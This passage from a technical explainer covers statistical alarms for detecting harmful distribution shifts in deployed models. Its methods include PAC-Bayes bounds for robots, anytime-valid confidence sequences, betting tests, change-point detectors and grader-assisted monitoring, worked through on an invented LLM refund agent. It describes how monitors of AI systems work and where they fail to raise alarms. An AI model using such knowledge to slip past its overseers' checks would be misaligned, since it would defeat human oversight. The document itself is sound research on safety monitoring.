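The 60 errors do not prove that the agent has broken the 10% limit, because a true risk of 6% or 9% also fits the data under this bound. A sharper bound for yes-or-no losses would raise the lower figure to about 9.3%, which is still below 10%. The errors are also consistent with the assumption that no kind of case has become more than five times as common, under which the risk could be as high as 17%.

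Each of these conclusions needs a different number of errors. The table uses Hoeffding's inequality throughout.

| Conclusion about the live environment | Errors needed in 500 reviewed decisions |
|---|---|
| The risk is higher than in the reference data | 48 (9.6%) |
| The risk is above the 10% limit | 81 (16.2%) |
| The risk has risen by more than eight percentage points | 88 (17.6%) |
| The environment lies outside the assumed set | 115 (23.0%) |

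The third row is the harmful-shift test from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. It needs more errors than the second row because it compares against an uncertain reference risk instead of the fixed 10% limit. An operator who cares about the limit should test it directly.

The last row is a different sort of alarm because it tests the assumptions behind the worst-case bound. If they were all true, the agent's risk could not exceed 17%, apart from a small chance that sampling error made one of the bounds wrong. Losses clearly above 17% would therefore show that at least one assumption is false. Perhaps some kind of request has become more than five times as common, or the shop has started to sell something absent from the reference data. The reviewers may also have become stricter, or someone may have changed the agent's instructions.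 The retailer couldn't tell which of these had happened from the alarm alone, and would have to stop relying on the bound until it found out.

Narrower assumptions are easier to refute. If the retailer had assumed that only the mix of requests could change, the worst-case risk would be 6%, or about 8% with sampling error in the mix and in the two error rates. By the sharper bound of 9.3%, 60 errors would refute that assumption, and the agent must then have become worse at handling at least one kind of request. The operator can therefore use a narrow set without trusting it completely, because a modest number of reviews can show that it was too narrow.

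Several loss alarms exist. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) compares a prediction model's losses in testing with its losses in use, and reports that this alarm distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones well. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies the same idea to the thresholds that turn a model's scores into decisions, such as whether to flag a case as unusual. Both papers concern prediction models, while the refund agent takes actions.

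### A robot that tests its own training bound

The closest existing system for a policy that acts comes from robotics. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) train a policy together with an upper bound on its risk. After deployment, their detector checks whether the robot's losses are compatible with that bound.

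An environment here is a single setting, such as a mug in a certain position or a room full of obstacles, and the robot attempts its task once in each. The distribution of environments counts as shifted only if the policy's risk is higher than it was in training. Any increase in risk counts, however small, but a new wall colour that doesn't affect how a drone flies does not.

The refund agent's bound was simple because staff reviewed decisions that had played no part in building the agent. Farid and colleagues' robots learn from the same settings that supply the bound, so their average loss in those settings is likely to be too flattering. *PAC-Bayes* theory corrects for this (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before training, the designer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies. Training turns it into another distribution P, and the robot receives one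 policy drawn at random from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of that policy is no higher than

$$\bar{C} = C_S + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{m}}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}},$$

where $C_S$ is its average loss in the m training settings. The term $D_2$ measures how far training has moved the distribution. It is the logarithm of the average squared density ratio between P and P₀, with the average taken over P₀. If training only slightly changes the designer's first guess, there is little room for the policy to have memorised the training settings, and the correction is small. A matching lower bound subtracts the square root instead of adding it.

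Most earlier PAC-Bayes bounds in robotics covered the average risk over all the policies in P. Testing such a bound would require trying many policies in each new setting. Farid and colleagues chose a version that covers the one policy the robot uses.

With δ = 1% and 10,000 training settings, the square root is at least 0.033. With 500 settings, it is at least 0.14, even if training changes nothing. The researchers report a bound of 0.1 for their grasping robot, which trained on 500 mugs. This is below 0.14, so it presumably comes from a tighter form of the same inequality.

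### Three possible answers

Once the robot has tried n new settings, the detector can use either of two tests, each of which returns "shifted", "not shifted" or "unknown".

One of them computes a *p-value*, which is the probability of losses at least as high as the observed ones if the risk had not risen. Let τ be the amount by which the average new loss exceeds $\bar{C}$, or 0 if it doesn't. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n losses exceeds its expected value by τ with probability at most $e^{-2n\tau^2}$. If the risk has not risen and the training bound holds, the expected loss is at most $\bar{C}$, so the p-value is at most

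$$e^{-2n\tau^2}.$$

If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 5%, the answer is "shifted". For the refund agent, the reference bound of 3.4% replaces $\bar{C}$, so τ is 0.12 − 0.034 = 0.086. With n = 500, the p-value is at most about 0.06%.

The other test, which uses an interval, subtracts a sampling margin $\gamma = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta')/(2n)}$ from the average new loss and reports a shift if the result is still above $\bar{C}$. This calculation put the refund agent's live risk at 5.9% or more. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′, where δ allows for an error in the training bound and δ′ for an error in the new sample. Farid and colleagues found that the p-value test performed slightly better, but only the interval test guarantees limits on both kinds of wrong answer, and the operator can set these limits separately.

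Both tests also work in the other direction, giving the answer "not shifted" if the new losses are far enough below the lower bound on the training risk and "unknown" otherwise. The answers "shifted" and "not shifted" can't occur together, because the same average can't be both above the upper bound and below the lower one.

The interval test needs many reviewed decisions to return "not shifted" for a system that rarely fails. The lower bound on the refund agent's reference risk is about 0.6%, so even if staff found no errors, they would need to review about 45,000 live decisions before the test could show that the risk was no higher than before. An agent that kept working as well as before would therefore get the answer "unknown" almost every time. A test against the retailer's own limit of 10% would be more useful. If 10 of 500 live decisions were wrong, Hoeffding's inequality would put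 the risk below 8.1%, which is enough to show that the agent meets the limit.

### Mugs, bowls and obstacles

In the grasping tests, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up 500 mugs of different shapes and sizes. The loss was 0 if the arm lifted the mug by 10 centimetres without touching it with the palm of the gripper, and 1 otherwise. The bound on the arm's risk was 0.1. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, both tests signalled a shift after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. Neither test signalled a shift for new mugs in simulation.

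The tests can be this fast because the change was so damaging. Three failures in three attempts give a p-value of at most $e^{-2 \times 3 \times 0.9^2}$, or 0.8%. For a refund agent whose error rate rises from 2% to 12%, the same test would need about 200 reviewed decisions to reach a p-value of 5%. The researchers also recalculated the result after each attempt, but the guarantee applies only to a single batch whose size is fixed beforehand.

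They then spread the mugs over a larger area, which made the task gradually harder. The signal for a shift grew as the arm failed more often. The tests detected a shift in simulation when the mugs could lie anywhere within a range of 0.4 metres, but only at 0.5 metres with the real arm.

The second task was to fly a small drone past obstacles, with a loss that grew as the drone came closer to one. The researchers used 10,000 simulated courses to choose P₀ and another 10,000 to train the final policy. For each level of difficulty, they drew 2,000 batches of 10 new courses. With both error limits set at 5%, neither test returned "shifted" for an easier distribution or "not shifted" for a harder one, but many results were "unknown" when the new risk was close to the old one. Raising the error limits to 40% replaced many of these with definite results. For uses where a missed shift would be dangerous,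 the researchers also tried a setting that allows up to 90% false alarms but wrongly returns "not shifted" at most 10% of the time.

On courses with four randomly placed obstacles, the drone's risk was 0.02 lower than in training, so there was nothing to warn about. The loss-based tests raised an alarm for 0.1% of batches, compared with 98.6% for MaxLogit and 100% for maximum softmax probability, two common detectors that look for unusual patterns in a neural network's outputs.

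The comparison was less one-sided on harder courses, where the common detectors caught more of the small increases in risk. An operator might accept some false alarms to catch them. But the detectors also exceeded the permitted 5% false-alarm rate on new courses drawn from the training distribution, so part of their apparent sensitivity came from a lower threshold.

In experiments with a real drone, a fan blew air across the course at up to about five metres per second. The drone's policy receives only a depth image, which looks the same with or without wind, so output-based detectors would miss the change. However, the drone flew closer to the obstacles, and the loss-based tests detected a shift at the highest fan setting. They raised no alarm in still air, although the drone had trained entirely in simulation.

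In the same hardware tests, the method failed to detect a change when the gaps between the obstacles were narrower. After 10 flights, the p-value was guaranteed only to be at most 0.19, well above the 0.05 threshold for an alarm. That figure implies an average loss about 0.29 above the training bound, whereas an alarm after 10 flights would have required a loss 0.39 above it. A drone could therefore perform much worse than in training without setting off the alarm, because there were too few flights to prove it.

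Farid and colleagues' bound covers only the distribution that produced the training settings, not a set of shifted ones. "Shifted" therefore means that the robot is doing worse than in training, not that it has crossed a limit on acceptable risk or that a worst-case assumption has failed. In principle, an operator could replace $\bar{C}$ with a worst-case bound and keep both tests, which would then check the worst-case assumptions. For the refund agent, that bound is 17%, so an error rate of 12% would give τ = 0 and no alarm. Farid and colleagues did not try this, but they do suggest replacing observed losses with predicted ones, so that the alarm could go off before a robot fails.

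## How can the alarm be checked continually without too many false alarms?

The loss alarms described so far, including Farid and colleagues' robot tests, have guaranteed error rates only for a single planned check. Operators would rather check the results every week, or after every reviewed decision, so they can act as soon as something goes wrong.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose the refund agent's true risk is exactly 10%, the highest the retailer accepts. (The agent's figures are still invented.) Staff review 200 decisions a week. Every Monday they run an ordinary 5% test on all the decisions reviewed so far to see whether the risk exceeds 10%. The first test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 13% after five weeks and about one in four after a year.

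If staff keep testing forever, a false alarm is certain. After t decisions, the number of errors typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{t}$, and the test allows for about 1.64 times that amount. But the largest deviations of a random sum grow slightly faster, as $\sqrt{t \log\log t}$, so one eventually exceeds the allowance. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) calls this a fundamental trap for people who monitor deployed models.

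Common monitoring tools can raise many false alarms when they are checked continually. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared methods for detecting changes in the standards of a language model that grades other models' answers. A rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continual checking raised false alarms on 3% of such streams. An older method, Page–Hinkley, also kept false alarms under control, but it needed extra data for calibration and missed a subtle change that made the grader more lenient.

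### Bounds that hold at every check

A bound or test is *anytime-valid* if its error guarantee holds however often someone checks it and whenever they stop. For a lower bound $L_t$ on a risk R, computed after t cases, this means the probability that $L_t$ ever exceeds R is at most δ.

The simplest way to get such a bound is to divide δ among the checks. If check number i may be wrong with probability $6\delta/(\pi^2 i^2)$, the probabilities add up to δ. With δ = 2.5% and Hoeffding's inequality, the sampling margin after 52 weekly checks is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a single planned check. If each check instead gets half the error probability of the one before, the margin after a year is 4.4 points, and it never falls below about 4.2, however many decisions staff review.

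Podkopaev and Ramdas compared these two divisions in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* and found the same pattern in simulations. Both divisions waste some of the allowance because they treat successive checks as unrelated, even though the checks share most of their data. A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds built to hold simultaneously at all times, which makes it tighter. In the simulations, a confidence sequence based on betting (explained below) was tighter than the bounds from either division and kept its error rate below the permitted 10% under continual checking. The error rate of an ordinary, uncorrected bound soon exceeded 10%.

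### Monitoring the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bounds to monitor the *running risk*, the average of the risks of all the cases so far. If the refund agent handles 5,000 cases at a risk of 2% and then 5,000 at 12%, its running risk is 7%. Their monitor computes an upper bound U on the reference risk once, before deployment, and an anytime-valid lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk after each new case or batch. It raises an alarm when

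$$L_t > U + \text{tolerance}.$$

Suppose the true running risk never exceeds the true reference risk plus the tolerance. An alarm can then occur only if U was below the true reference risk, which has probability at most $\delta_S$, or if $L_t$ was above the true running risk at some time, which has probability at most $\delta_T$. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$.

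The losses must have a known maximum and the cases must be independent, but the environment may change in any way, including gradually. If the risk drifts, the lower bound must not assume a constant average. Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical Bernstein bound, whose margin depends on how much the losses vary and is much narrower than Hoeffding's when mistakes are rare. The operator can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit, such as the retailer's 10%, and then no longer needs $\delta_S$.

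The first test of the monitor used simulated data with two overlapping classes, where a change in the share of one class made a classifier less accurate. The test had 1,000 reference cases, a tolerance of five percentage points and up to 2,000 new cases. The monitor detected larger increases in risk more often and sooner than smaller ones, and the betting-based bounds did best. In another simulation, the share of the class that the classifier handled badly rose by ten points after every 200 cases, and the monitor consistently detected the harm.

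On real images, the monitor distinguished harmful changes from merely visible ones. A network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits that were blurred, moved or overlaid with a zigzag line. With a tolerance of ten points, only moving the digits consistently raised an alarm, although a person would probably find that change the least troublesome. Five separately trained networks gave the same result. In a test on photographs with three levels of added fog, only the thickest fog consistently raised an alarm.

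For comparison, Podkopaev and Ramdas tried *conformal test martingales*, which test whether new cases come from one unchanging distribution. These behaved similarly during slow drifts, whether harmless or harmful. If the harmful distribution was already in place when monitoring began, the martingales detected nothing, because the new cases all came from that same distribution. The risk monitor avoids this problem by comparing new cases with a fixed reference.

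In the image tests, each stream was either clean or altered from the start, and the correct labels were available immediately. A refund agent is more likely to work well for months before something changes, and a late change is harder to detect with a running average.

Two extensions use the same alarm rule. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* supplements scarce true labels with machine-generated ones. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) covers models that keep updating themselves. It compares the average risk of all versions so far with the risk of the original version. A retailer that often rewrites its agent's instructions could make the same comparison, but an alarm would not show which version had raised the risk.

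### Testing by betting

Timans, Verma and colleagues take a different approach in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the agent's risk is above a limit ε. If $z_i$ is the loss in case i, the gambler's wealth after t cases is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \varepsilon)\bigr).$$

The gambler must choose the stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing the outcome of case i. The stake must be at least 0 and less than 1/ε, so that the wealth can't become negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

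For the refund agent, let ε = 10% and δ = 2.5%, so the alarm goes off at a wealth of 40. With a stake of about 2.2, each wrong decision triples the wealth and each right one multiplies it by 7/9. Four wrong decisions in a row at the start would raise the wealth to 81 and set off the alarm. If the agent's risk is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At a risk of 2%, the average multiplier is about 0.82. With any stake λ, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(risk − ε), which can't exceed 1 while the risk stays at or below ε.

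This also limits false alarms. Let p be the probability that the wealth ever reaches 40 when the risk has never exceeded 10%. A gambler who stops on reaching 40 has an expected wealth of at least 40p. But the expected wealth can't exceed the one unit the gambler started with, so p is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. This is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. The argument needs only that the risk of each decision, given everything that happened before, is at most ε. The cases don't have to be independent, which is useful for a retailer whose fraudulent claims arrive in clusters.

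The game also produces the betting-based bounds used by Podkopaev and Ramdas. Their method runs a separate game against every possible limit, discards each limit for which the gambler's wealth has reached 1/δ, and takes the smallest remaining limit as the lower bound on the risk.

### How long detection takes

If the true error rate r is above ε, the stake that makes the wealth grow fastest is (r − ε)/(ε(1 − ε)). The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

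$$g = r \ln\frac{r}{\varepsilon} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\varepsilon}$$

per case, which is the KL divergence between the two error rates. The alarm takes about ln(1/δ)/g cases. If the refund agent's error rate is 30%, g is 0.154, and since ln 40 is 3.69, detection takes about 24 cases. If the error rate is 12%, g is only 0.0021 and detection takes about 1,750.

At 200 reviews a week, the first delay is less than a day and the second is almost nine weeks. If the agent handles 5,000 requests a week, it would make about 5,300 wrong decisions in those nine weeks, about 900 more than at an error rate of 10%. Close to the limit, halving the gap between the error rate and the limit roughly quadruples the delay, so an error rate of 11% would take about 6,800 cases to detect.

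The choice of limit matters just as much. If the retailer tested against its reference bound plus the tolerance (3.4% + 8% = 11.4%), it would need about 21,000 cases to detect an error rate of 12%, instead of 1,750.

All these figures assume that the gambler knows the true error rate and bets accordingly. A gambler who bets as if the rate were 12% needs about 95 cases to detect a rate of 30%. The opposite mistake is worse, because a gambler who bets as if the rate were 30% loses money over time when the true rate is 12%, and will probably never raise the alarm. The false-alarm guarantee still holds with badly chosen stakes, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor detects anything.

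Timans and colleagues therefore adjust the stake to the losses seen so far. The stake grows when the average loss is far above ε and the losses vary little, and it is 0 while the average is below ε. Their formula is a cautious approximation. At a known error rate of 30%, it would give a stake of 0.8 instead of 2.2, and the alarm would need about 35 cases.

Three tests compared this method with a simple monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the average observed loss exceeds ε. Each test monitored about 100 possible settings of a model's decision threshold, with ε and δ both at 10%, and was repeated 50 times. In one test, a classifier had to flag unfamiliar photographs, which made up a growing share of its inputs. Another used satellite images of land that changed over five years, and the third used readings from a ship's turbine as it wore out. Some versions of the monitors used only the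 most recent cases. The delays below are measured in cases and averaged.

| Data and cases used | Delay, simple average | Delay, betting | Settings for which the simple average exceeded 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, all | 408 | 563 | 4% |
| Photographs, last 50 | 77 | 349 | 71% |
| Satellite images, all | 166 | 262 | 2% |
| Satellite images, last 365 | 137 | 239 | 3% |
| Turbine, all | 1,373 | 1,416 | 0% |
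| Turbine, last 50 | 146 | 394 | 9% |

The betting monitor raised no false alarms at any setting in these tests, so it was more cautious than the 10% limit required. The simple average was always faster, but this is partly misleading because an alarm that comes too early counts as a negative delay. In a separate test without a growing shift, the average over the last 10 photographs had a mean delay of −226. With the turbine data, however, an average over the last 200 readings raised no false alarms and had a shorter delay than betting (293 readings against 419). An operator with good records of past shifts might find a window that works as well, but it would not be guaranteed to work for the next shift.

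Timans and colleagues also tried collecting several cases at each step. With 50 photographs per step and a window of 50 steps, the betting monitor's delay fell from 349 steps to 131. This is quicker if cases already arrive in batches, but it requires checking about 6,500 photographs instead of 349, so it would not save the retailer's reviewers any work.

### What the two tests ask

Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the average risk since launch has exceeded the limit, while Timans and colleagues test whether the risk has exceeded it at any time. If the refund agent has a risk of 20% every Saturday and 5% on other days, its long-run average is about 7%. With a limit of 10%, an alarm from the running-risk monitor would be false, but one from the betting monitor would be correct because the Saturday risk exceeds the limit. The betting monitor might still not raise an alarm, because its bets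 can lose on the other six days what they gain on Saturdays.

The averaging causes a more serious problem when risk rises suddenly after a long period of low risk. Suppose the agent's risk is 2% for 10,000 reviewed cases and then jumps to 30%. The agent has made about 200 mistakes by then, and a limit of 10% would allow 1,000, so the average stays below 10% for another 4,000 cases. If the risk rises only to 12%, the average takes another 40,000 cases to reach 10%. The lower bound on the running risk crosses the limit even later.

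Asking about each moment separately doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a good spell also drains the gambler's wealth. With the stake of 2.2, the wealth shrinks by about 20% per case at a risk of 2%, so 10,000 good cases leave practically nothing. The gambler would then need about 14,600 cases at a risk of 30% to reach 40. Timans and colleagues derive a rough worst-case delay that grows in proportion to the length of the good spell. Their adaptive stake avoids the drain because it is zero while the average loss is below ε, but if that average covers the whole history, the gambler doesn't start betting until the same 4,000 cases have passed.

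With a sliding window that bases the stake on only the last 200 cases, the gambler starts betting sooner, about 57 cases after the jump to 30%. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because each stake depends only on past losses. It would fail if the operator also computed the wealth from recent cases alone, because that would repeatedly give the gambler new money.

### Starting again

Giving the gambler new money is reasonable if the operator accounts for it. The retailer could start a new betting test each month, so the gambler would never have more than a month's losses to win back. But each test has its own 2.5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 26%.

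*Change-point detectors* start a new test at every case. Each test looks for a change that began at its own starting point, and the detector raises an alarm when any one test has enough evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that their monitor can be converted into a change-point detector. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that if each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm, called the *average run length*, is at least 1/δ cases.

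*E-detectors* (2022) gives a general method for building such detectors from betting tests. Suppose a new gambler with one unit of money joins at every case, and the alarm goes off when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches A. While the risk stays at or below ε, their expected combined wealth can't exceed the number of units paid in. They hold at least A units at a false alarm, so a false alarm takes at least A cases on average. The operator only needs to track the total. After every case, they add 1 to it and multiply the result by the new multiplier.

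Page's cumulative sum from 1954 has a betting version that uses only one gambler. Whenever the gambler's wealth falls below 1, the operator raises it to 1 before the next case. It never exceeds the combined wealth of the many gamblers, so the same limit on false alarms applies.

If the retailer chooses A = 10,000, it will average at most one false alarm per 10,000 reviewed cases, or about one a year at 200 reviews a week. The delay is then roughly ln(10,000)/g, no matter how long the agent has worked well beforehand. The table compares this delay with that of a running average after 10,000 cases at a risk of 2%, and with that of a single betting test that happens to start just when the risk changes. Both betting columns assume the best stake for the new error rate.

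| New error rate | Running average passes 10% after | Single betting test | Change-point detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 80,000 cases | 6,800 | 17,100 |
| 12% | 40,000 | 1,750 | 4,400 |
| 15% | 16,000 | 300 | 750 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 83 | 207 |
| 30% | 4,000 | 24 | 60 |

A single betting test may run for decades with at most a 2.5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but a change-point detector will almost certainly raise one eventually if the risk stays right at the limit. Even if the average time to a false alarm is 10,000 cases, one can come much earlier, and in the worst case the chance of one in the first 1,000 would be roughly 10%. False alarms would be far rarer for an agent whose risk stays at 2%. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that detectors which control the false-alarm probability often take longer to detect a change.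 If an alarm only makes staff review more decisions, one false alarm a year seems well worth accepting to catch a jump to 30% within 60 cases.

The operator still has to choose a stake without knowing the new error rate. *E-detectors* proposes running several detectors with different stakes and averaging them, which preserves the limit on false alarms. If the retailer splits the money equally between a stake for 12% and one for 30%, the alarm takes at most about 330 extra cases at an error rate of 12% and about 5 at 30%. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a survey of such methods, the number of detectors needed depends on the alarm threshold and on how small a change the operator wants to detect.

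Other detectors use confidence sequences instead of bets. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies one such detector to harmful shifts in a model's loss, and the more the loss rises, the shorter the expected delay. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the general method can also be used when the operator doesn't know the average before the change. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) also uses restarts, combining them with a monthly test of whether a credit model's estimates still separate risky loans from safe ones. The test takes the month's number of defaults as given, so a recession that raises defaults across all loans doesn't trigger it.

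### Taking the limit from a worst-case bound

So far ε has been the highest risk the retailer accepts, but it could also be a worst-case bound. Neither Podkopaev and Ramdas nor Timans and colleagues tried this in their experiments, though the mathematics allows it.

If only the mix of requests can change, by a factor of at most five, the refund agent's worst-case risk is about 8%, including sampling error. A betting test with ε = 8% would detect an error rate of 12% after about 390 cases, compared with 1,750 for a limit of 10%. As in the single planned check, an alarm would refute the assumption about the mix but would not prove that the risk is above 10%. If everything may change, the bound is 17%, and the test would need about 72 cases to detect an error rate of 30%.

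A margin alarm can use the same test. When everything may change, it amounts to a loss alarm set at 2%, as explained earlier, so the gambler bets that the error rate is above 2%. If the agent's error rate had doubled from 2% to 4%, the alarm would go off after about 465 cases, while the agent was still well within the retailer's limit. But an agent whose true error rate was 2.1% all along would eventually set it off too.

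The bound is an estimate, so it adds a second source of error. If it has a probability $\delta_S$ of being too low and the betting test has an error allowance of $\delta_T$, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, by the same argument as for the running risk. Using an estimate also slows detection. If the retailer knew that the average risk was exactly 2%, the worst case with everything allowed to change would be 10% instead of 17%, and detecting an error rate of 30% would take 24 cases instead of 72.

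If staff recompute the bound every month with a 2.5% chance of error each time, the chance that at least one of twelve bounds is too low could reach 30%. They can prevent this by dividing the allowed chance of error among the months, or by using an anytime-valid upper bound on the reference risk. The limit may also vary from case to case, as long as staff set it before they see the outcome. They must not widen the uncertainty set after looking at the losses they are testing.

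Recomputing ε from the agent's own recent results is more dangerous. Suppose the error rate rises slowly from 2% to 4%, then 8%. With a cap of five, the worst-case risk used as the limit rises from 10% to 20%, then 40%. The limit stays far above the losses, so the gambler never wins. The retailer can avoid this by calculating ε only from reference data that staff have approved, and by running a second test against the fixed limit of 10%, with its own share of the error allowance.

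## What if outcomes arrive late, rarely or not at all?

The loss alarms described so far assume that staff soon find out whether a reviewed decision was right, but often they can't. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) points out that credit scores and medical diagnoses concern future outcomes, so nobody can check them immediately. In hospitals, finding the true answer may require a clinician to read through a patient's records, which is slow and expensive (*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026).

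The retailer has similar problems. (All its figures are still invented.) Staff have time to review only 200 of the 5,000 decisions made each week. If they relied on payment disputes that take six weeks to arrive, an agent whose error rate had jumped to 12% would make 3,600 wrong decisions before they learned of the first error. The agent's decisions also hide some outcomes, because customers will probably complain if it refuses a valid claim but won't if it gives them an undeserved refund.

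### A few reviewed decisions and many predicted ones

The retailer could use a second language model, the grader, to mark every decision as right or wrong. The grader costs little to run but makes mistakes, so staff need to measure and correct its bias. Zhang, Cai, Yu and Simeone build this correction into the running-risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

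Suppose staff review 200 randomly chosen decisions and find 24 wrong (12%). The grader marks 30 of the same 200 as wrong (15%), so it overstates the error rate by three percentage points. It also marks 16% of 3,000 unreviewed decisions as wrong. Subtracting the three points gives an estimated risk of 13%. The general formula is

$$\hat{R} = \eta\,\bar{g}_{\text{unreviewed}} + \left(\bar{u}_{\text{reviewed}} - \eta\,\bar{g}_{\text{reviewed}}\right),$$

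where $\bar{u}$ is the average loss according to staff, $\bar{g}$ is the average loss according to the grader, and η is the weight on the grader. The bracket is the correction term. With η = 1, the estimate is 13%. With η = 0, it ignores the grader and is 12%.

If staff choose the reviewed decisions at random from current traffic, the grader's expected mark is the same in both groups. The two grader terms then cancel on average, leaving the true risk. The monitor therefore keeps its false-alarm guarantee however bad the grader is. The guarantee holds even if the grader has changed since last month, because the correction uses current decisions.

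A bad grader does make the estimate less precise. Suppose the grader's 30 marks include 18 of the 24 real mistakes. The standard error from the 200 reviews alone is 2.3 percentage points. With η = 1 it falls only to 2.2, because the grader's own mistakes add noise. The weight that gives the smallest variance is

$$\eta^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(u, g)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(g)},$$

where n is the number of reviewed decisions and N the number of unreviewed ones. Here it is about 0.53, which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. That is as precise as about 310 reviews without a grader. Even with unlimited unreviewed decisions, the equivalent would be only about 325 reviews, so the retailer would gain more from a better grader than from grading more decisions.

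Nobody knows the covariance in advance, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the best weight from the previous 60 steps. They must not use the current batch to set the weight, because the two grader terms might then no longer cancel.

Another drawback of the method is that an estimate based on losses between 0 and 1 can now fall anywhere between −η and 1 + η, so the time-uniform bounds need a wider margin. Predicted outcomes speed up the alarm only if they reduce the variance enough to make up for the wider margin. After a large jump in risk, a monitor that uses only reviewed decisions can raise the alarm sooner.

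### How much time the predictions saved

Zhang and colleagues ran tests in which each step had one case with a true label (the known right answer) and 15 without. In one test, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, answered benchmark questions. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions that a larger related model had answered wrongly. The running risk passed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the label-only monitor at about step 530, so the predictions shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220.

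In the other main task, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures. The risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800. When the classifier's own confidence replaced the separate grader, the alarms came at about steps 760 and 790. A label-free monitor, described below, raised no alarm during the test.

The quality of the grader made more difference than the choice of weight. On the question-answering task, with the weakest of five graders and a fixed weight of 1, the alarm came at step 528 on average, almost the same as with no grader. Adapting the weight reduced this to 509. With GPT-4.1, the strongest grader, the alarm came at step 461 with the fixed weight and 450 with the adaptive one.

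These savings are modest, and the researchers allowed a high chance of a false alarm: 25%, of which 20 percentage points were for errors in the live data. In their approximate formula, the delay is proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowance for live data. Lowering δ to the retailer's 2.5% would make the delays about 2.3 times as long.

They also tested the method on a radio receiver, which gets true labels from symbols that the transmitter inserts and the receiver already knows. The retailer could likewise submit invented refund requests with known answers. However, the known symbols pass through the same channel as the real data, whereas invented requests would not follow the current mix of real ones. Invented requests would therefore be better at revealing a change in the agent than a change in its customers.

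### No reviewed decisions

If every outcome arrives six weeks late, staff can only correct the grader for the bias it had six weeks ago, and must assume that the bias hasn't changed. Label-free monitors need a similar assumption, because they learn how reliable their predictions are from the reference data and receive no true outcomes afterwards.

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the errors of the first. They then choose a threshold above which the second model flags a case. Suppose such a model flags 180 of the retailer's 10,000 reference decisions, of which 150 are wrong and 30 are right. False flags therefore make up 0.3% of all decisions. If the model later flags 12% of live decisions and false flags are still no more than 0.3%, at least 11.7% of the decisions must be wrong. In symbols,

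$$R \ge P(\text{flagged}) - P(\text{flagged, right}) \ge P(\text{flagged}) - 0.3\%.$$

The first inequality is always true. The second is an assumption that replaces the missing outcomes. It requires false flags, averaged over the time since launch, to be no more common than in the reference data. New customers who write unusual but valid requests could break this assumption and cause a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues checked it against true outcomes and found that it held in only about half of their tests, though the excess in false flags was often below one percentage point. Subtracting this excess from the bound would restore the guarantee, but an operator without outcomes doesn't know its size.

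When losses can take many values, they track the share of high losses instead of the average loss. An error model that predicts the size of errors badly may still rank cases well enough for this. In their first tests, the error models explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but usually no more than a quarter of the flagged cases were flagged wrongly.

They compared the method with a simpler one that treats predicted losses as real. On artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, their method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have detected with true outcomes, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. They also trained income models on one US state's census data from 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. Here their method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were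 false. The simpler method detected 1%, and 19% of its alarms were false.

These figures come from a more sensitive version of the test, which counts only the mistakes that the second model flags. For the refund agent, it would compare live decisions with a reference rate of 1.5% instead of 2%. An alarm means that detectable mistakes have become more common, which doesn't strictly prove that total risk has risen. The stricter version had much less power and missed every shift in a dataset of Californian house prices.

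Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty as the score, so they don't need to train a second model. They also weaken the assumption. The true risk equals the share of flagged cases, minus the share of false flags, plus the share of unflagged mistakes. The bound therefore remains valid if any increase in false flags is no larger than the share of unflagged mistakes. For right-or-wrong losses, the bound is valid exactly when this condition holds, so no weaker assumption could work. Checking the condition still requires true outcomes, as they acknowledge.

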